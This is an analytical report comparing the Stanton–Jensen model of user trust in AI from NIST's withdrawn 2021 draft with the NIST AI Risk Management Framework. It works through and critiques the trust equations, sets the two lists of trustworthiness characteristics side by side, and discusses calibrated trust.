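# The Stanton–Jensen Model of User Trust and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

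## Two NIST documents on trust and trustworthy AI

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is trustworthy if its properties justify relying on it, whether or not anyone does. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system whose behaviour they cannot fully predict or control. A person's trust may not match a system's trustworthiness. Some bank customers may distrust a cash machine that always dispenses the right amount, and queue for the counter instead. A driver may trust a navigation app because it has usually been right, and follow its outdated map onto a road that closed last year.

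The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, has published one document on user trust in AI and another on trustworthy AI. In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, Stanton and Jensen (2021) proposed equations for how a user comes to trust an AI system. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), hereafter the Framework, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, and it lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system. Stanton and Jensen's document remained a draft, and NIST withdrew it three weeks before releasing the Framework.

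Bonnie Muir, one of the first people to study trust in automation, pointed out in 1994 that some people used cash machines and others did not, although the machines were the same for everybody. Muir reasoned that the cause had to be "something they bring to the situation". Stanton and Jensen use this example to introduce the idea that people can trust or distrust a machine.

Reliance, as distinct from trust, is what a person does with a system, such as following its advice. An employee whose firm has scrapped its paper forms will rely on the new software even if she distrusts it. Experiments after Muir's paper confirmed that operators could report how far they trusted an automated system, that its properties influenced their trust in sensible ways, and that trust correlated with use. Trust is therefore a fair guide to reliance, although people sometimes use systems they distrust. Trust is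 calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that the user neither over-relies nor under-relies on it.

Engineers have defined trustworthiness by how a system performs. Stanton and Jensen trace the word "trustworthy" in computing to a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees that he wanted customers to be able to count on systems being available, reliable and secure. Standards bodies later wrote similar definitions. One defines trustworthiness as an item's ability to perform "as and when required", which engineers can break down into characteristics and test, though users may still not trust a system that passes every test.

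### The 2021 draft

The draft's title page lists Brian Stanton, a psychologist in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, first and Theodore Jensen second. It gives Jensen's affiliation as the University of Connecticut, but when NIST announced the draft in May 2021, it called him a NIST computer scientist. Jensen has since worked at NIST on how people see and use AI. NIST's publication search for Jensen returns a 2024 study of what experts and the general public think of AI, and a taxonomy of AI uses from the same year. NIST's *Theodore Jensen (Fed)* page also lists him as first author of the planning manual for ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST evaluation programme that includes trials with ordinary users.

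Stanton and Jensen wrote mainly for other researchers. Their 29-page draft ends with seven open questions, including how to rate risk, and they call their central equation "illustrative". The draft imposed no obligations on anyone. Their practical concern was that a system that meets all its technical requirements may still go unused if people do not trust it.

Stanton and Jensen start from engineers' list of nine technical characteristics that an AI system needs, such as accuracy and reliability, which they call necessary but not sufficient for trust. To find what is missing, they look at trust between people. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, they treat trust as a way of reducing complexity. Nobody can work out everything another person might do, so people count on some outcomes and stop thinking about the rest. They draw most on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust in organisations,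 in which trust depends on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity *as the trusting person perceives them*.

Distrust can also be useful in this account. In one experiment, participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them. Most people guess that each number goes up by two and test only sequences that fit the guess, so they never learn that any increasing sequence would work. Participants primed with distrust were more likely to test sequences that broke their own rule, and they did better. This is a small laboratory result about numbers, but it counts against the assumption that more trust is always better.

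Stanton and Jensen draw on two bodies of research to extend trust between people to trust in machines. Communication researchers found that people are polite to computers and apply gender stereotypes to them. The original experiments used experienced computer users and plain text interfaces. Human factors researchers, who study people at work with equipment, argued that operators cannot know everything about an automated system, just as they cannot know everything about a colleague. Stanton and Jensen think AI makes this problem worse, because it takes on tasks that people cannot do themselves and may answer the same request differently later if it has learned something new. Users therefore have to judge the system on partial knowledge. Their trust depends on perceived trustworthiness, which is their own judgement of the system for a particular task. The system's real qualities affect trust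 only as far as users perceive them.

The argument is plausible, but Stanton and Jensen ran no experiments of their own and relied entirely on other people's. They doubt that all of those findings will apply to AI. For instance, people tend to expect automation to perform flawlessly, so its mistakes are unusually damaging to trust, but Stanton and Jensen question how far that expectation will persist with AI. When the draft came out, Stanton told NIST that the model needed feedback about work that could validate it experimentally.

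### The withdrawal

The draft is dated 2 March 2021, and NIST took comments on it until 30 July. On the project's web page, *AI User Trust*, NIST promised that the authors would review all the comments before publishing a final version. They never published one. NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 and now keeps the text online for historical purposes only.

NIST gave no reason for the withdrawal. The notice is a standard form that includes a warning that another publication "indicated below" may have replaced the withdrawn one, but NIST listed none. The Framework came out 22 days later, on 26 January, but nothing in the notice shows that it replaced the withdrawn publication or that NIST had decided the model was wrong. On the project page, last updated in March 2025, NIST still describes the work as foundational for its later research on measuring trust. This suggests that NIST has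 not repudiated it, though the description refers to the project as a whole and does not endorse the equations.

### The Framework

The Framework's cover names no personal author, though NIST's suggested citation credits Tabassi (2023). NIST developed the text through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the Framework but did not require companies to follow it. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may accept, but tells organisations to follow any existing regulations and sector rules.

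The AI Risk Management Framework is meant to help organisations manage the risks of AI. Half of the text explains those risks and sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy systems. The other half divides risk management into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The framework is written mainly for what NIST calls "AI actors", the people who perform or manage the design, development, deployment, evaluation and use of AI systems. It places end users and affected communities mostly in a separate audience that informs the main one. The 2021 draft, by contrast, is entirely about how a user decides whether to trust a machine.

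NIST says little in the Framework about how people come to trust a system. It expects that managing risks will help make systems more trustworthy and so "cultivate public trust". Stanton and Jensen had already questioned whether making a system more trustworthy leads people to trust it. They argued that an improvement increases trust only if users perceive it and care about it for their task, and that two users may respond to the same improvement differently. NIST does not contradict them outright, since it writes only that risk management will "help", but the Framework does not explain how greater trustworthiness leads to public trust.

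### How the two documents relate

As a summary of the trust model, "from technical trustworthiness to perceived trust" describes an argument within the 2021 draft. It can be misread as a history of NIST's thinking, in which the agency began with system characteristics and only later considered users. NIST published the draft about users before the Framework, which centres on system characteristics.

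NIST was working on both user trust and system trustworthiness in 2021. Stanton and Jensen wrote that their paper was meant to complement the work on system trustworthiness. They cited a 2019 NIST plan for the technical characteristics and noted that privacy was added later. Research on users' trust and perceptions continued at NIST after 2023, some of it by Jensen, so the reverse story, in which NIST tried the user's view and then gave it up for the engineer's, does not fit either.

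NIST made this slightly less clear when it announced the draft by describing the nine factors as different from the technical requirements it was developing with industry. In the draft itself, the nine factors are technical characteristics, under the names that engineers use. Stanton and Jensen add the user's judgement of how much each one matters and whether it is good enough.

The Framework shows no sign of drawing on the draft. It does not cite NISTIR 8332, the draft's number in NIST's report series, or mention Stanton or Jensen. It does refer readers to other NIST research, including two 2021 reports on explaining AI decisions, one of which covers the psychology of explanation. The Playbook, an online companion to the Framework, suggests actions for each part of it. In the Playbook's *Measure* chapter, the reference lists for validity, safety, security, transparency, explainability and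 privacy also omit the trust draft, though the explainability list includes the same two reports.

Any resemblance between the two lists of characteristics is poor evidence of borrowing, because the Framework does not cite the draft and both documents share a source. Stanton and Jensen cite the 2019 plan, which NIST also names as one of the mandates for the Framework. Someone on the Framework team may still have read the draft.

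### The Framework under revision

Version 1.0 is still the current text, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* of the Framework. The Framework refers to diversity, equity and inclusion in a heading under Govern, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and in an appendix, which lists experts in that field among the people who should help design a system. It does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change", though one item under Measure covers the environmental impact of training and running models.

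None of the three subjects is one of the seven characteristics. The closest characteristic is fairness, under which NIST discusses equality, equity and discrimination. It is unclear whether NIST will keep that wording. By early December 2026 it had released no revised text, and the Playbook will change only after the Framework does. NIST is still building on the 2023 version. In April 2026 it published a concept note on applying the Framework to critical infrastructure such as power and water, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* home page.

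Newer NIST pages use "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". According to NIST's *Human-Centered SI* page, an executive order of 29 September 2026 has the agency use the new term in new work, while earlier documents keep the old one.

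## How the trust model works

Stanton and Jensen assume that users cannot fully know a complex system and so act on their perceptions of it. Their equations have two main factors, one for the user and one for the system as the user sees it.

Both factors come from older research. In a 2004 review, Lee and See argued that trust mattered more as automation became more complex. Hoff and Bashir later reviewed the experiments that followed and found that trust varies with the person's disposition, the situation, and what the person has learned from the system's performance and design. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust between people has a similar structure, with a general tendency to trust, perceived risk, and the perceived qualities of the other party.

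### The equations

In the model, a user *u* deals with a system *s* in a context *a*, which means the task and its setting. The user's trust, *T*, is the product of two numbers:

*T = UTP × PST*

User Trust Potential (UTP) is the user's general readiness to trust AI. It depends only on attributes of the user, such as personality, culture, age, technical competence and experience with other AI systems. Perceived System Trustworthiness (PST) depends on the user, the system and the context. Both range from 0 to 1. Someone with a UTP of 0 distrusts every AI system, however trustworthy it seems. When UTP is 1, the user's trust depends entirely on PST, so it is not blind trust.

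PST is also a product:

*PST = UX × PTT*

User experience (UX) covers what the system is like to use, apart from its technical qualities. Its main component is usability, meaning how efficient, effective and satisfying the system is. Stanton and Jensen want a single usability score and mention an existing method that combines task time, errors, completed tasks and satisfaction. They leave open which of these measures affect trust.

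PTT is Perceived Technical Trustworthiness, the user's judgement of nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. Each characteristic has a pertinence, *p*, and a sufficiency, *s* (not to be confused with the system *s* above). Pertinence is how much the characteristic matters to the user in this context, and sufficiency is how good its value seems, given the risk. PTT is the sum of the nine products:

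*PTT = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p₉s₉*

The user rates the importance of each characteristic, for example from 1 to 10. Dividing each rating by the sum of all nine gives that characteristic's pertinence, so the pertinences add up to 1. If only one characteristic matters, its pertinence is 1, and if only two matter equally, each has a pertinence of 0.5. Pertinences change with the context, as Muir had earlier proposed for the importance of the components of a machine's perceived trustworthiness.

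Sufficiency is the measured value of the characteristic, *m*, divided by the risk of the context, *r*:

*s = m ÷ r*

The value is a percentage, and the risk is rated from 1 (low) to 10 (high). An accuracy of 90% therefore has a sufficiency of 0.9 at risk 1 but 0.09 at risk 10.

Stanton and Jensen compare the sum to expected utility in decision theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. In their version, pertinence replaces probability and sufficiency replaces value. Since all nine characteristics share the same risk rating, PTT simplifies to the weighted average of the nine measured values, divided by the risk.

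The multiplications are provisional. Stanton and Jensen first write trust as an unspecified function of UTP and PST, and PST as an unspecified function of UX and PTT. They then choose multiplication, and assume the factors are independent, "for illustrative purposes". They acknowledge that the factors may not be independent, because people who are more willing to trust AI may also see any particular system as more trustworthy. They treat the result as the likelihood that the user will trust the system, but warn against taking trust to be literally a matter of chance.

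### The doctor and the student

Stanton and Jensen work through two examples. In the first, a doctor in a critical care unit receives diagnoses from an AI system, and the risk is 10. In the second, a student on a college campus gets suggestions from a music recommender, and the risk is 2.

The doctor is 56 and risk averse, with little technical competence but a lot of experience with AI. The student is 26 and adventurous, with a lot of technical competence but little experience with AI. Stanton and Jensen use these attributes to describe each person's UTP, but don't convert them into a number. They give no number for user experience either, so neither example produces a value for trust.

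Stanton and Jensen give all the ratings and values needed to calculate PTT, but they do not calculate the total. The contributions and totals in this table were calculated from those inputs for this report.

| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Value, diagnostic system | Contribution to PTT | Student's rating | Value, music system | Contribution to PTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 0.012 | 9 | 90% | 0.092 |
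| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 0.013 | 9 | 95% | 0.097 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 0.012 | 9 | 85% | 0.087 |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 0.005 | 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 0.005 | 3 | 30% | 0.010 |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 0.012 | 2 | 2% | 0.000 |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 0.013 | 2 | 5% | 0.001 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 0.002 | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** (before rounding) | 65 | | **0.074** | 44 | | **0.288** |

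The doctor rates explainability, safety and accountability highest, because she has to explain the diagnosis to the patient and take full responsibility for it in a dangerous setting. The student cares most about accuracy, reliability and resiliency. He wants music he likes, whenever he wants it, from a system that adapts when he rejects a song.

The doctor and the student both rate accuracy 9 out of 10, and both systems are 90% accurate. For the doctor, accuracy has a pertinence of 9 ÷ 65, or 0.138, and a sufficiency of 0.09, so it contributes about 0.012. For the student, its pertinence is 9 ÷ 44, or 0.205, and its sufficiency is 0.45, so it contributes about 0.092, more than seven times as much. Most of the difference comes from the risk, and the rest comes from the student rating fewer other characteristics highly, which gives accuracy a larger share.

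The draft contains some arithmetic errors. Stanton and Jensen give 9 ÷ 65 as 0.1238, using 0.12 in their table, and 3 ÷ 65 as 0.07, when it is 0.046. These errors have little effect, since the doctor's total is still about 0.073 with the printed weights.

The student's PTT is almost four times the doctor's, even though the diagnostic system meets its user's priorities better than the music system does. Before the division by risk, the diagnostic system's weighted average is 74%, compared with 58% for the music system. If both users faced a risk of 10, the student's PTT would fall to 0.058, below the doctor's 0.074.

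The doctor gave accountability one of her highest ratings, but the system has none. Raising the system's accountability from zero to 100% would increase her total only from 0.074 to 0.089, because the model adds the scores, so strengths elsewhere can make up for a failure. A doctor who must answer for the diagnosis would probably care more about accountability than this small increase implies.

### The ceiling on trust

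The formula limits how trustworthy any system can seem. The pertinences add up to 1 and no measured value can exceed 100%, so the weighted average is at most 1, and PTT is at most 1 divided by the risk. At risk 10, a perfect system, with 100% on all nine characteristics, scores 0.1. Multiplying by UTP and UX, which are at most 1, cannot raise that score. If *T* is the likelihood that the user will trust the system, the doctor has at most a one in ten chance of trusting a perfect diagnostic system.

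That does not fit how people behave. People board airliners and accept general anaesthetics. They may be relying on the people and institutions behind the technology as much as on the machines, but high stakes clearly do not rule out a high level of trust.

Stanton and Jensen call their central equation illustrative. If the equations only illustrate which factors matter, nobody should take 0.1 as a prediction, and the exact number is not a problem. However, the formula also gets comparisons wrong. A system at risk 1 with a weighted average of only 11% scores 0.11, which is higher than the perfect system at risk 10. A user may well be more comfortable with a flawed music recommender than with a good diagnostic system, because a bad song does no harm. It is much less plausible that the user would see a nearly useless recommender as more trustworthy than a faultless diagnostic system.

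The problem comes from dividing by risk. Stanton and Jensen describe sufficiency as a judgement of whether a value is good enough for the context, which suggests a standard that rises with the stakes. A user might want 60% accuracy from a music recommender and 99% from a diagnostic system, and be satisfied once the system reached that level. Division sets no such standard and reduces all values by the same proportion, even perfect ones.

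The result also depends on an arbitrary scale. If users rated risk from 1 to 5, the same perfect system in the riskiest setting would score 0.2 instead of 0.1. With a scale from 0 to 1, sufficiency could exceed 100%. The steps on the original scale are also uneven, since raising risk from 1 to 2 halves PTT, while raising it from 9 to 10 lowers PTT by only a tenth.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treated trust and perceived risk as separate, and suggested that people act on their trust when it exceeds the risk they perceive. Stanton and Jensen report this distinction, but their equation includes perceived risk in the calculation of trust. Comparing the resulting trust with the risk, to predict whether a person would rely on the system, would therefore count the risk twice.

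The model is supposed to describe perceptions, yet its formula for sufficiency uses measured values, such as the system's measured accuracy. The formula works only if the user knows and believes those values. A model of perception would need the accuracy that the user thinks the system has, which may be quite different.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a 2025 review of papers from two conferences on AI and society, found that researchers often confuse measuring trust, a psychological state, with measuring the properties that warrant it.

 

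*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a user perceives, but the formula for sufficiency blurs the distinction. By contrast, the chatbot prototype that Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built in *CRiDiT* estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness separately, then compares them.

### What researchers have tested since

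Four of the draft's seven open questions concern the inputs to PTT: how to measure pertinence, what counts as sufficient, what scale sufficiency should use, and how to rate risk. The other three concern which attributes make up User Trust Potential (UTP), which measures of user experience (UX) influence trust, and how they do so. Elsewhere in the draft, Stanton and Jensen say that the relationships between UTP and PST, and between UX and PTT, also need research.

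Later studies have mostly addressed the more basic question of whether questionnaires can measure trust in AI. In a NIST study published in 2025, Jensen, Haber and Choong gave existing questionnaires about trust in automation to a group of federal employees and a group from the general public. Participants imagined using AI systems in various contexts, then reported their trust and other relevant judgements. According to NIST, the scores in both groups related to the expected causes and consequences of trust in ways "mostly in line with trust theory".

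The public half of the study appears to match NIST's *Questionnaire Exploring Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, a plan NIST submitted for federal approval with Jensen as principal investigator. NIST planned to recruit 1,200 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assign 200 to each of six versions of the survey. Half would answer a trust scale by Jian and colleagues, and the other half a scale by Malle. Within each half, one group would read that the AI systems were 75% accurate, another that they were 99% accurate, and a third would read nothing about accuracy. The final sample may have been different. NIST ruled out generalising beyond the participants, who were to be workers with a record of accurate work on the site.

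A design like this could come close to testing the equations. In the draft's examples, raising accuracy from 75% to 99% would add about 0.025 to the student's PTT but only 0.003 to the doctor's. The formula therefore implies that better accuracy increases trust most where the stakes are low. Many people would expect the opposite, so the prediction is worth checking. Researchers would need each participant to rate the risk and all nine characteristics. They would also have to compare the formula with rival ones, a comparison NIST does not report.

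The scale by Jian and colleagues is popular, but the original paper reported no test of its reliability or validity, according to expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025). Its developers tested single words, but the finished scale consists of statements, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested those.

Newer work has filled some of the gap. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested whether the scores would follow a system's performance and predict people's intentions to use it. Participants read about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app, and the researchers varied how well the system performed. The scores predicted intentions to rely on the system, as did those from a three-item version of the scale. But intentions reported after reading a short description are weaker evidence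 than decisions made with a real system.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) analyzed the same scale and found two factors, trust and distrust, rather than one. If these are separate attitudes, a person can have a lot of both, and the model's single number for *T* cannot represent that. Stanton and Jensen cite research suggesting that the healthiest working relationships often combine high trust with high distrust, as in "trust but verify", but they did not include this idea in their equations.

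The PT-LLM-8 questionnaire comes closer to what PTT is supposed to capture. It measures how trustworthy users think large language models are, as an overall score or item by item. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* recommends it for checking whether technical safeguards are reflected in users' perceptions. Researchers could use an independent measure like this to test whether the weighted sum predicts anything, though the questionnaire's own validation doesn't show that the sum is valid.

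The model's more general claim, that trust depends on the user, the system and the context, *T(u, s, a)*, has held up better. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, conclude that trust in AI varies across all three. They also describe trust as dynamic, but the model's equations have no term for time. At best, the equations describe a user's trust at one moment, and they would need new values after the user saw the system make a mistake.

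## The two lists of characteristics compared

Eight of the nine characteristics in the trust model also appear in the Framework, though several share an entry there. Objectivity is the exception.

| 2021 draft | Framework | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability | Valid and reliable | Accuracy now comes under validity; validity and robustness are new |
| Security, resiliency | Secure and resilient | Two entries became one |
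| Safety | Safe | None |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Transparency is new |
| Explainability | Explainable and interpretable | Interpretability is new |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | None |
| Objectivity | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness and managed bias take the place of objectivity |

The Framework's list has fewer entries than Stanton and Jensen's, but its seven entries cover more qualities, 13 in all. Stanton and Jensen do not list five of these: validity, robustness, transparency, interpretability and fairness.

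Usability is on neither list. The trust model treats it as part of user experience, which multiplies the combined score for all nine characteristics. None of the Framework's seven characteristics covers user experience, so a system could do well on all of them and still be slow and frustrating to use.

### What the characteristics mean

Stanton and Jensen do not define their nine characteristics. Their list of tables includes a table of definitions, but the document does not contain it. NIST explains its terms in the Framework and takes many of the definitions from international standards.

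A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Accuracy is how close its results come to the true values, or to values accepted as true. Robustness is the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including some its designers did not anticipate. A diagnostic system that does well on one hospital's scans and badly on another's may be accurate at the first hospital, but it is not robust.

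The Framework's definition of reliability is close to one that Stanton and Jensen quote for trustworthiness as a whole, the ability to perform "as and when required". The Framework treats performing as required as only one part of trustworthiness.

Under defined conditions, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. A resilient system withstands unexpected events, or fails gracefully if necessary. Security includes resilience but also covers protection against attacks and unauthorised access. A characteristic can have the same name in both lists but a different meaning. In Stanton and Jensen's music example, resiliency means that the recommender adapts when the student rejects a song, which has little to do with surviving an attack.

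NIST distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability, which people often confuse. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system reached a decision, and interpretability can show why it did so and what the result means for the user. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a model scored her application (transparency) and how it calculated the score (explainability), but still not know what the score means for her next application (interpretability). Accountability, which concerns who must answer for the outcome, presupposes transparency.

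Privacy covers the norms and practices, such as control over personal data, that protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity. Fairness includes concerns for equality and equity. NIST sets no single standard for it, because ideas of fairness differ between cultures and may change with the application.

### Why managed bias is not objectivity

Stanton and Jensen treat objectivity as something a system can have completely, and their diagnostic system scores 100% on it. By contrast, NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a paper that helped prepare the Framework, accepts that nobody can eliminate bias entirely and proposes to identify and reduce the harmful kinds.

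The Framework describes three kinds of bias. Systemic bias can come from datasets, an organisation's practices, or wider society. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples. Human-cognitive bias comes from how people perceive a system's output and fill in what is missing.

Suppose a hospital has long underdiagnosed a disease in women. A system trained on a perfectly representative sample of its records could learn to do the same, an example of systemic bias. A doctor might then accept the result because it came from a computer, an example of human-cognitive bias. An engineer who tested the system against those records might find nothing wrong.

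NIST warns that people often see AI systems as more objective than humans, whether or not the systems are. In the trust model, a high score for objectivity raises trust, but the Framework treats the impression of objectivity as a concern for risk managers.

Managing bias does not guarantee fairness either. In NIST's example, a system's predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups, but people with disabilities cannot use it.

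### How the Framework's list developed

The trust model's list goes back to NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan for technical standards. A box in the plan lists eight characteristics, in the same order as the 2021 draft but without privacy. The executive summary lists seven, leaving out accountability. It groups privacy with ethics and governance as matters that might have lacked enough scientific basis for standards.

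Congress probably prompted the additions. The law that ordered the Framework, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade*, required NIST to define aspects of trustworthiness including transparency, robustness, fairness, validation and interpretability, which match the five new qualities. The law omits objectivity, but that does not explain why NIST dropped it, because the law also omits accuracy, reliability and accountability, which NIST kept.

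When NIST asked the public for ideas about the Framework on 28 July 2021, its list of characteristics differed from the one in the trust draft. Route Fifty's *NIST seeks input on AI risk management framework* (2021) quotes the request, which lists "mitigation of unintended and/or harmful bias" among the characteristics. Comments on the trust draft were open for another two days, so NIST was briefly consulting on both lists.

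In its October 2021 taxonomy, NIST sorted the characteristics into three groups and introduced one group as "How AI systems are perceived". The first item in the paper's reference list is Stanton and Jensen's draft, although no numbered citation in the text points to it. People preparing the Framework therefore knew about the trust model, but the final version does not cite it, and the reference alone does not show that the model influenced them.

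The Framework's first full draft, from March 2022, kept the three groups. NIST defined technical characteristics as factors "under the direct control of AI system designers and developers" that can be measured with standard criteria. These were accuracy, reliability, robustness, and resilience or security. Socio-technical characteristics concerned how people use and perceive AI systems, and comprised explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and managing bias. The third group, guiding principles, comprised fairness, accountability and transparency.

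By that classification, only four of Stanton and Jensen's nine "technical" characteristics are technical: accuracy, reliability, resiliency and security. The three that their doctor cares about most (explainability, safety and accountability) are not. In March 2022, NIST described explainability as the user's perception of how a model works, which is close to how Stanton and Jensen think about trustworthiness in general.

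In the second draft, of August 2022, NIST dropped the groups and listed the present seven characteristics, although fairness was third and is now last. In the final version, NIST calls all seven socio-technical.

### The same names, judged by different people

NIST's announcement of the trust draft distinguished the nine factors from technical requirements, but a picture caption in it implies that the factors are properties of the program being scored. In the caption's example, a music program and a cancer program score the same on all nine factors but users might trust only the music program, so the scores can't be users' opinions.

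Stanton and Jensen expected the scores to come from standards that NIST's groups on trustworthiness were developing. The difference NIST had in mind is therefore best understood as whether the user or the engineer judges the scores.

### Adding up strengths or finding the weakest link

Because the trust model adds up nine contributions, giving the doctor's system full accountability would raise her perceived technical trustworthiness (PTT) only from 0.074 to 0.089. If the developers left accountability at zero and perfected the other eight characteristics, PTT would be almost as high, at 0.085.

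Accuracy is no more essential than accountability in this calculation. If the system's accuracy fell from 90% to zero and nothing else changed, PTT would drop only from 0.074 to 0.061.

NIST rules this out in the Framework. It calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows them as the base for the other characteristics. It also says that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Taken literally, that means a system's overall score is its lowest score on any characteristic. The doctor's system would score zero because it has no accountability.

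The music recommender would also get zero, because it has no objectivity, accountability or privacy. That seems too harsh for a system that suggests songs, and NIST adds that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. A more sensible rule would consider only the characteristics that the user rates 9 or 10 for importance. The music system's lowest score would then be 85%, for resiliency, while the diagnostic system's would still be zero. This reverses the order under the adding rule, which puts the diagnostic system ahead by 74% to 58% before the division by risk.

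These are only possible readings of the phrase, since the Framework contains no formula. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. The weakest-link wording was also a late change. In August 2022, NIST was still describing trustworthiness as "greater than the sum of its parts".

This wording does not fit easily with NIST's advice to balance the characteristics against each other. An organisation might accept slightly lower accuracy to get a model that people can interpret. If the weakest characteristic limits trustworthiness, that tradeoff makes sense only while accuracy remains good enough, and NIST does not specify how good that is. NIST's roadmap for the Framework still lists guidance on such tradeoffs as a future task.

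Stanton and Jensen's description of the nine characteristics is closer to the Framework than their equation is. They call all nine necessary for trust, but the equation gives a PTT of 0.288 to a music system that lacks three of them. The model then multiplies PTT by user experience, so a user experience score of zero reduces trust to zero. A system that is always wrong can still receive some trust if it is pleasant to use.

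Adding is easier to defend as a description of psychology. The equation is meant to describe how users judge a system, even if they judge badly, and they may well forgive a serious fault in a system that is otherwise impressive. But Stanton and Jensen offer no data showing that users let strengths offset faults in this way.

Chris McClean, whose comments on the Framework's drafts NIST published in a file labelled Avanade, objected that only the people or organisations behind a system can be accountable, not the system itself. If McClean is right, the doctor's 0% for accountability describes the hospital or the supplier, and no change to the software alone would raise it. NIST kept accountability on the list but acknowledges in the final version that accountability and transparency also depend on a system's "external setting".

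### Whose judgement counts

In the trust model, only the user judges the AI. Stanton and Jensen describe this person in their abstract as "the human affected by the AI", as if the user and the affected person were always the same. In their own medical example, though, the doctor uses the diagnostic system, but a wrong diagnosis harms the patient. The doctor rates privacy 2 out of 10, although much of the private information is presumably the patient's. The patient might rate it much higher, but the equation does not include that rating.

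NIST's December 2021 concept paper for the Framework had already named those who may suffer harm from AI systems as an audience and "a key motivating factor". McClean later made the same point in comments on the March 2022 draft, which NIST had written partly in terms of operators and consumers. Those terms leave out people whom a facial recognition system identifies and pedestrians in the path of a driverless car.

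In the final version, NIST warns that the communities an AI system may harm "are not always direct users", and it wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to deploy a system. The definition of transparency, which in the March 2022 draft concerned the information available to a user, now covers anyone who interacts with a system, even unknowingly.

The Framework involves more judges, but it is still partly subjective. NIST calls trustworthiness "a social concept" and expects some characteristics to matter more than others in a given situation, much as pertinence varies in the trust model. It also recognises that a developer and a deployer may perceive the same system differently. The trust model depends on engineers' measurements, so both documents combine measurement with human judgement. However, Stanton and Jensen want to predict one person's trust, whereas NIST wants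 organisations to make decisions they can justify to others.

### Two uses of risk

In the trust model, the user rates the risk of the context, and a high rating lowers perceived trustworthiness. The Framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Organisations are supposed to manage this risk, partly by making their systems more trustworthy.

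The trust model's single risk rating does not separate likelihood from seriousness. Critical care gets a 10, presumably because a wrong diagnosis there could kill someone. The likelihood of a wrong diagnosis depends largely on the system's accuracy, which the equation already includes, so a user who also considered that likelihood when rating the risk would count it twice.

NIST also revised its description of how risk relates to trustworthiness. In March 2022, it wrote that the two are "inversely related". McClean replied that riskier systems, such as driverless vehicles, should have to be *more* trustworthy. NIST and McClean were arguably talking about different risks. Better brakes make a driverless car less likely to hit someone, but a collision at speed remains just as dangerous, which is why the car needs good brakes. In the final version, NIST makes the more modest statement that approaches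 which enhance trustworthiness "can reduce negative AI risks".

A safeguard can affect both calculations without changing the diagnostic system. If a second doctor checked every diagnosis, fewer errors would reach patients, so the risk in the Framework's sense would fall. If the first doctor then rated the risk 5 instead of 10, her PTT would double to 0.147.

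## Calibrated trust as a matter of risk management

A doctor who trusts a diagnostic system too much may accept a wrong diagnosis without checking it, while one who trusts it too little may dismiss a correct one. Either mistake can harm the patient, and an organisation that looks only for faults in the system will miss both.

In their 2004 review, Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in an automated system and the system's capabilities. Over-trust exceeds those capabilities and can lead to misuse, where people rely on the system when they should not. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of them and can lead to disuse, where people reject help they could have used.

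Lee and See also define resolution as how finely trust follows differences in capability. A doctor's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a system that is right 95% of the time only slightly more than one that is right 60% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular time. For example, a doctor might trust the system on chest X-rays but not on rare blood disorders, and trust it less after a faulty update. Without this specificity, a person's trust may be about right on average but wrong in most individual cases.

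### The 2021 draft and adoption

Stanton and Jensen cite Lee and See's review but do not discuss calibration. The word "calibrated" appears once in their draft, in the title of a 2019 paper that they list as a reference but never cite in the text.

Stanton and Jensen's stated concern is adoption, and they end by hoping that research on trust will help large parts of the population use and accept AI. They do not want people to trust bad systems, since they expect trust to grow when a system is technically trustworthy and users see that it is good enough. But adoption is a poor target for risk management, because a user who over-trusts a faulty system still counts as a success. An organisation that aimed for calibrated trust would sometimes have to lower its users' trust.

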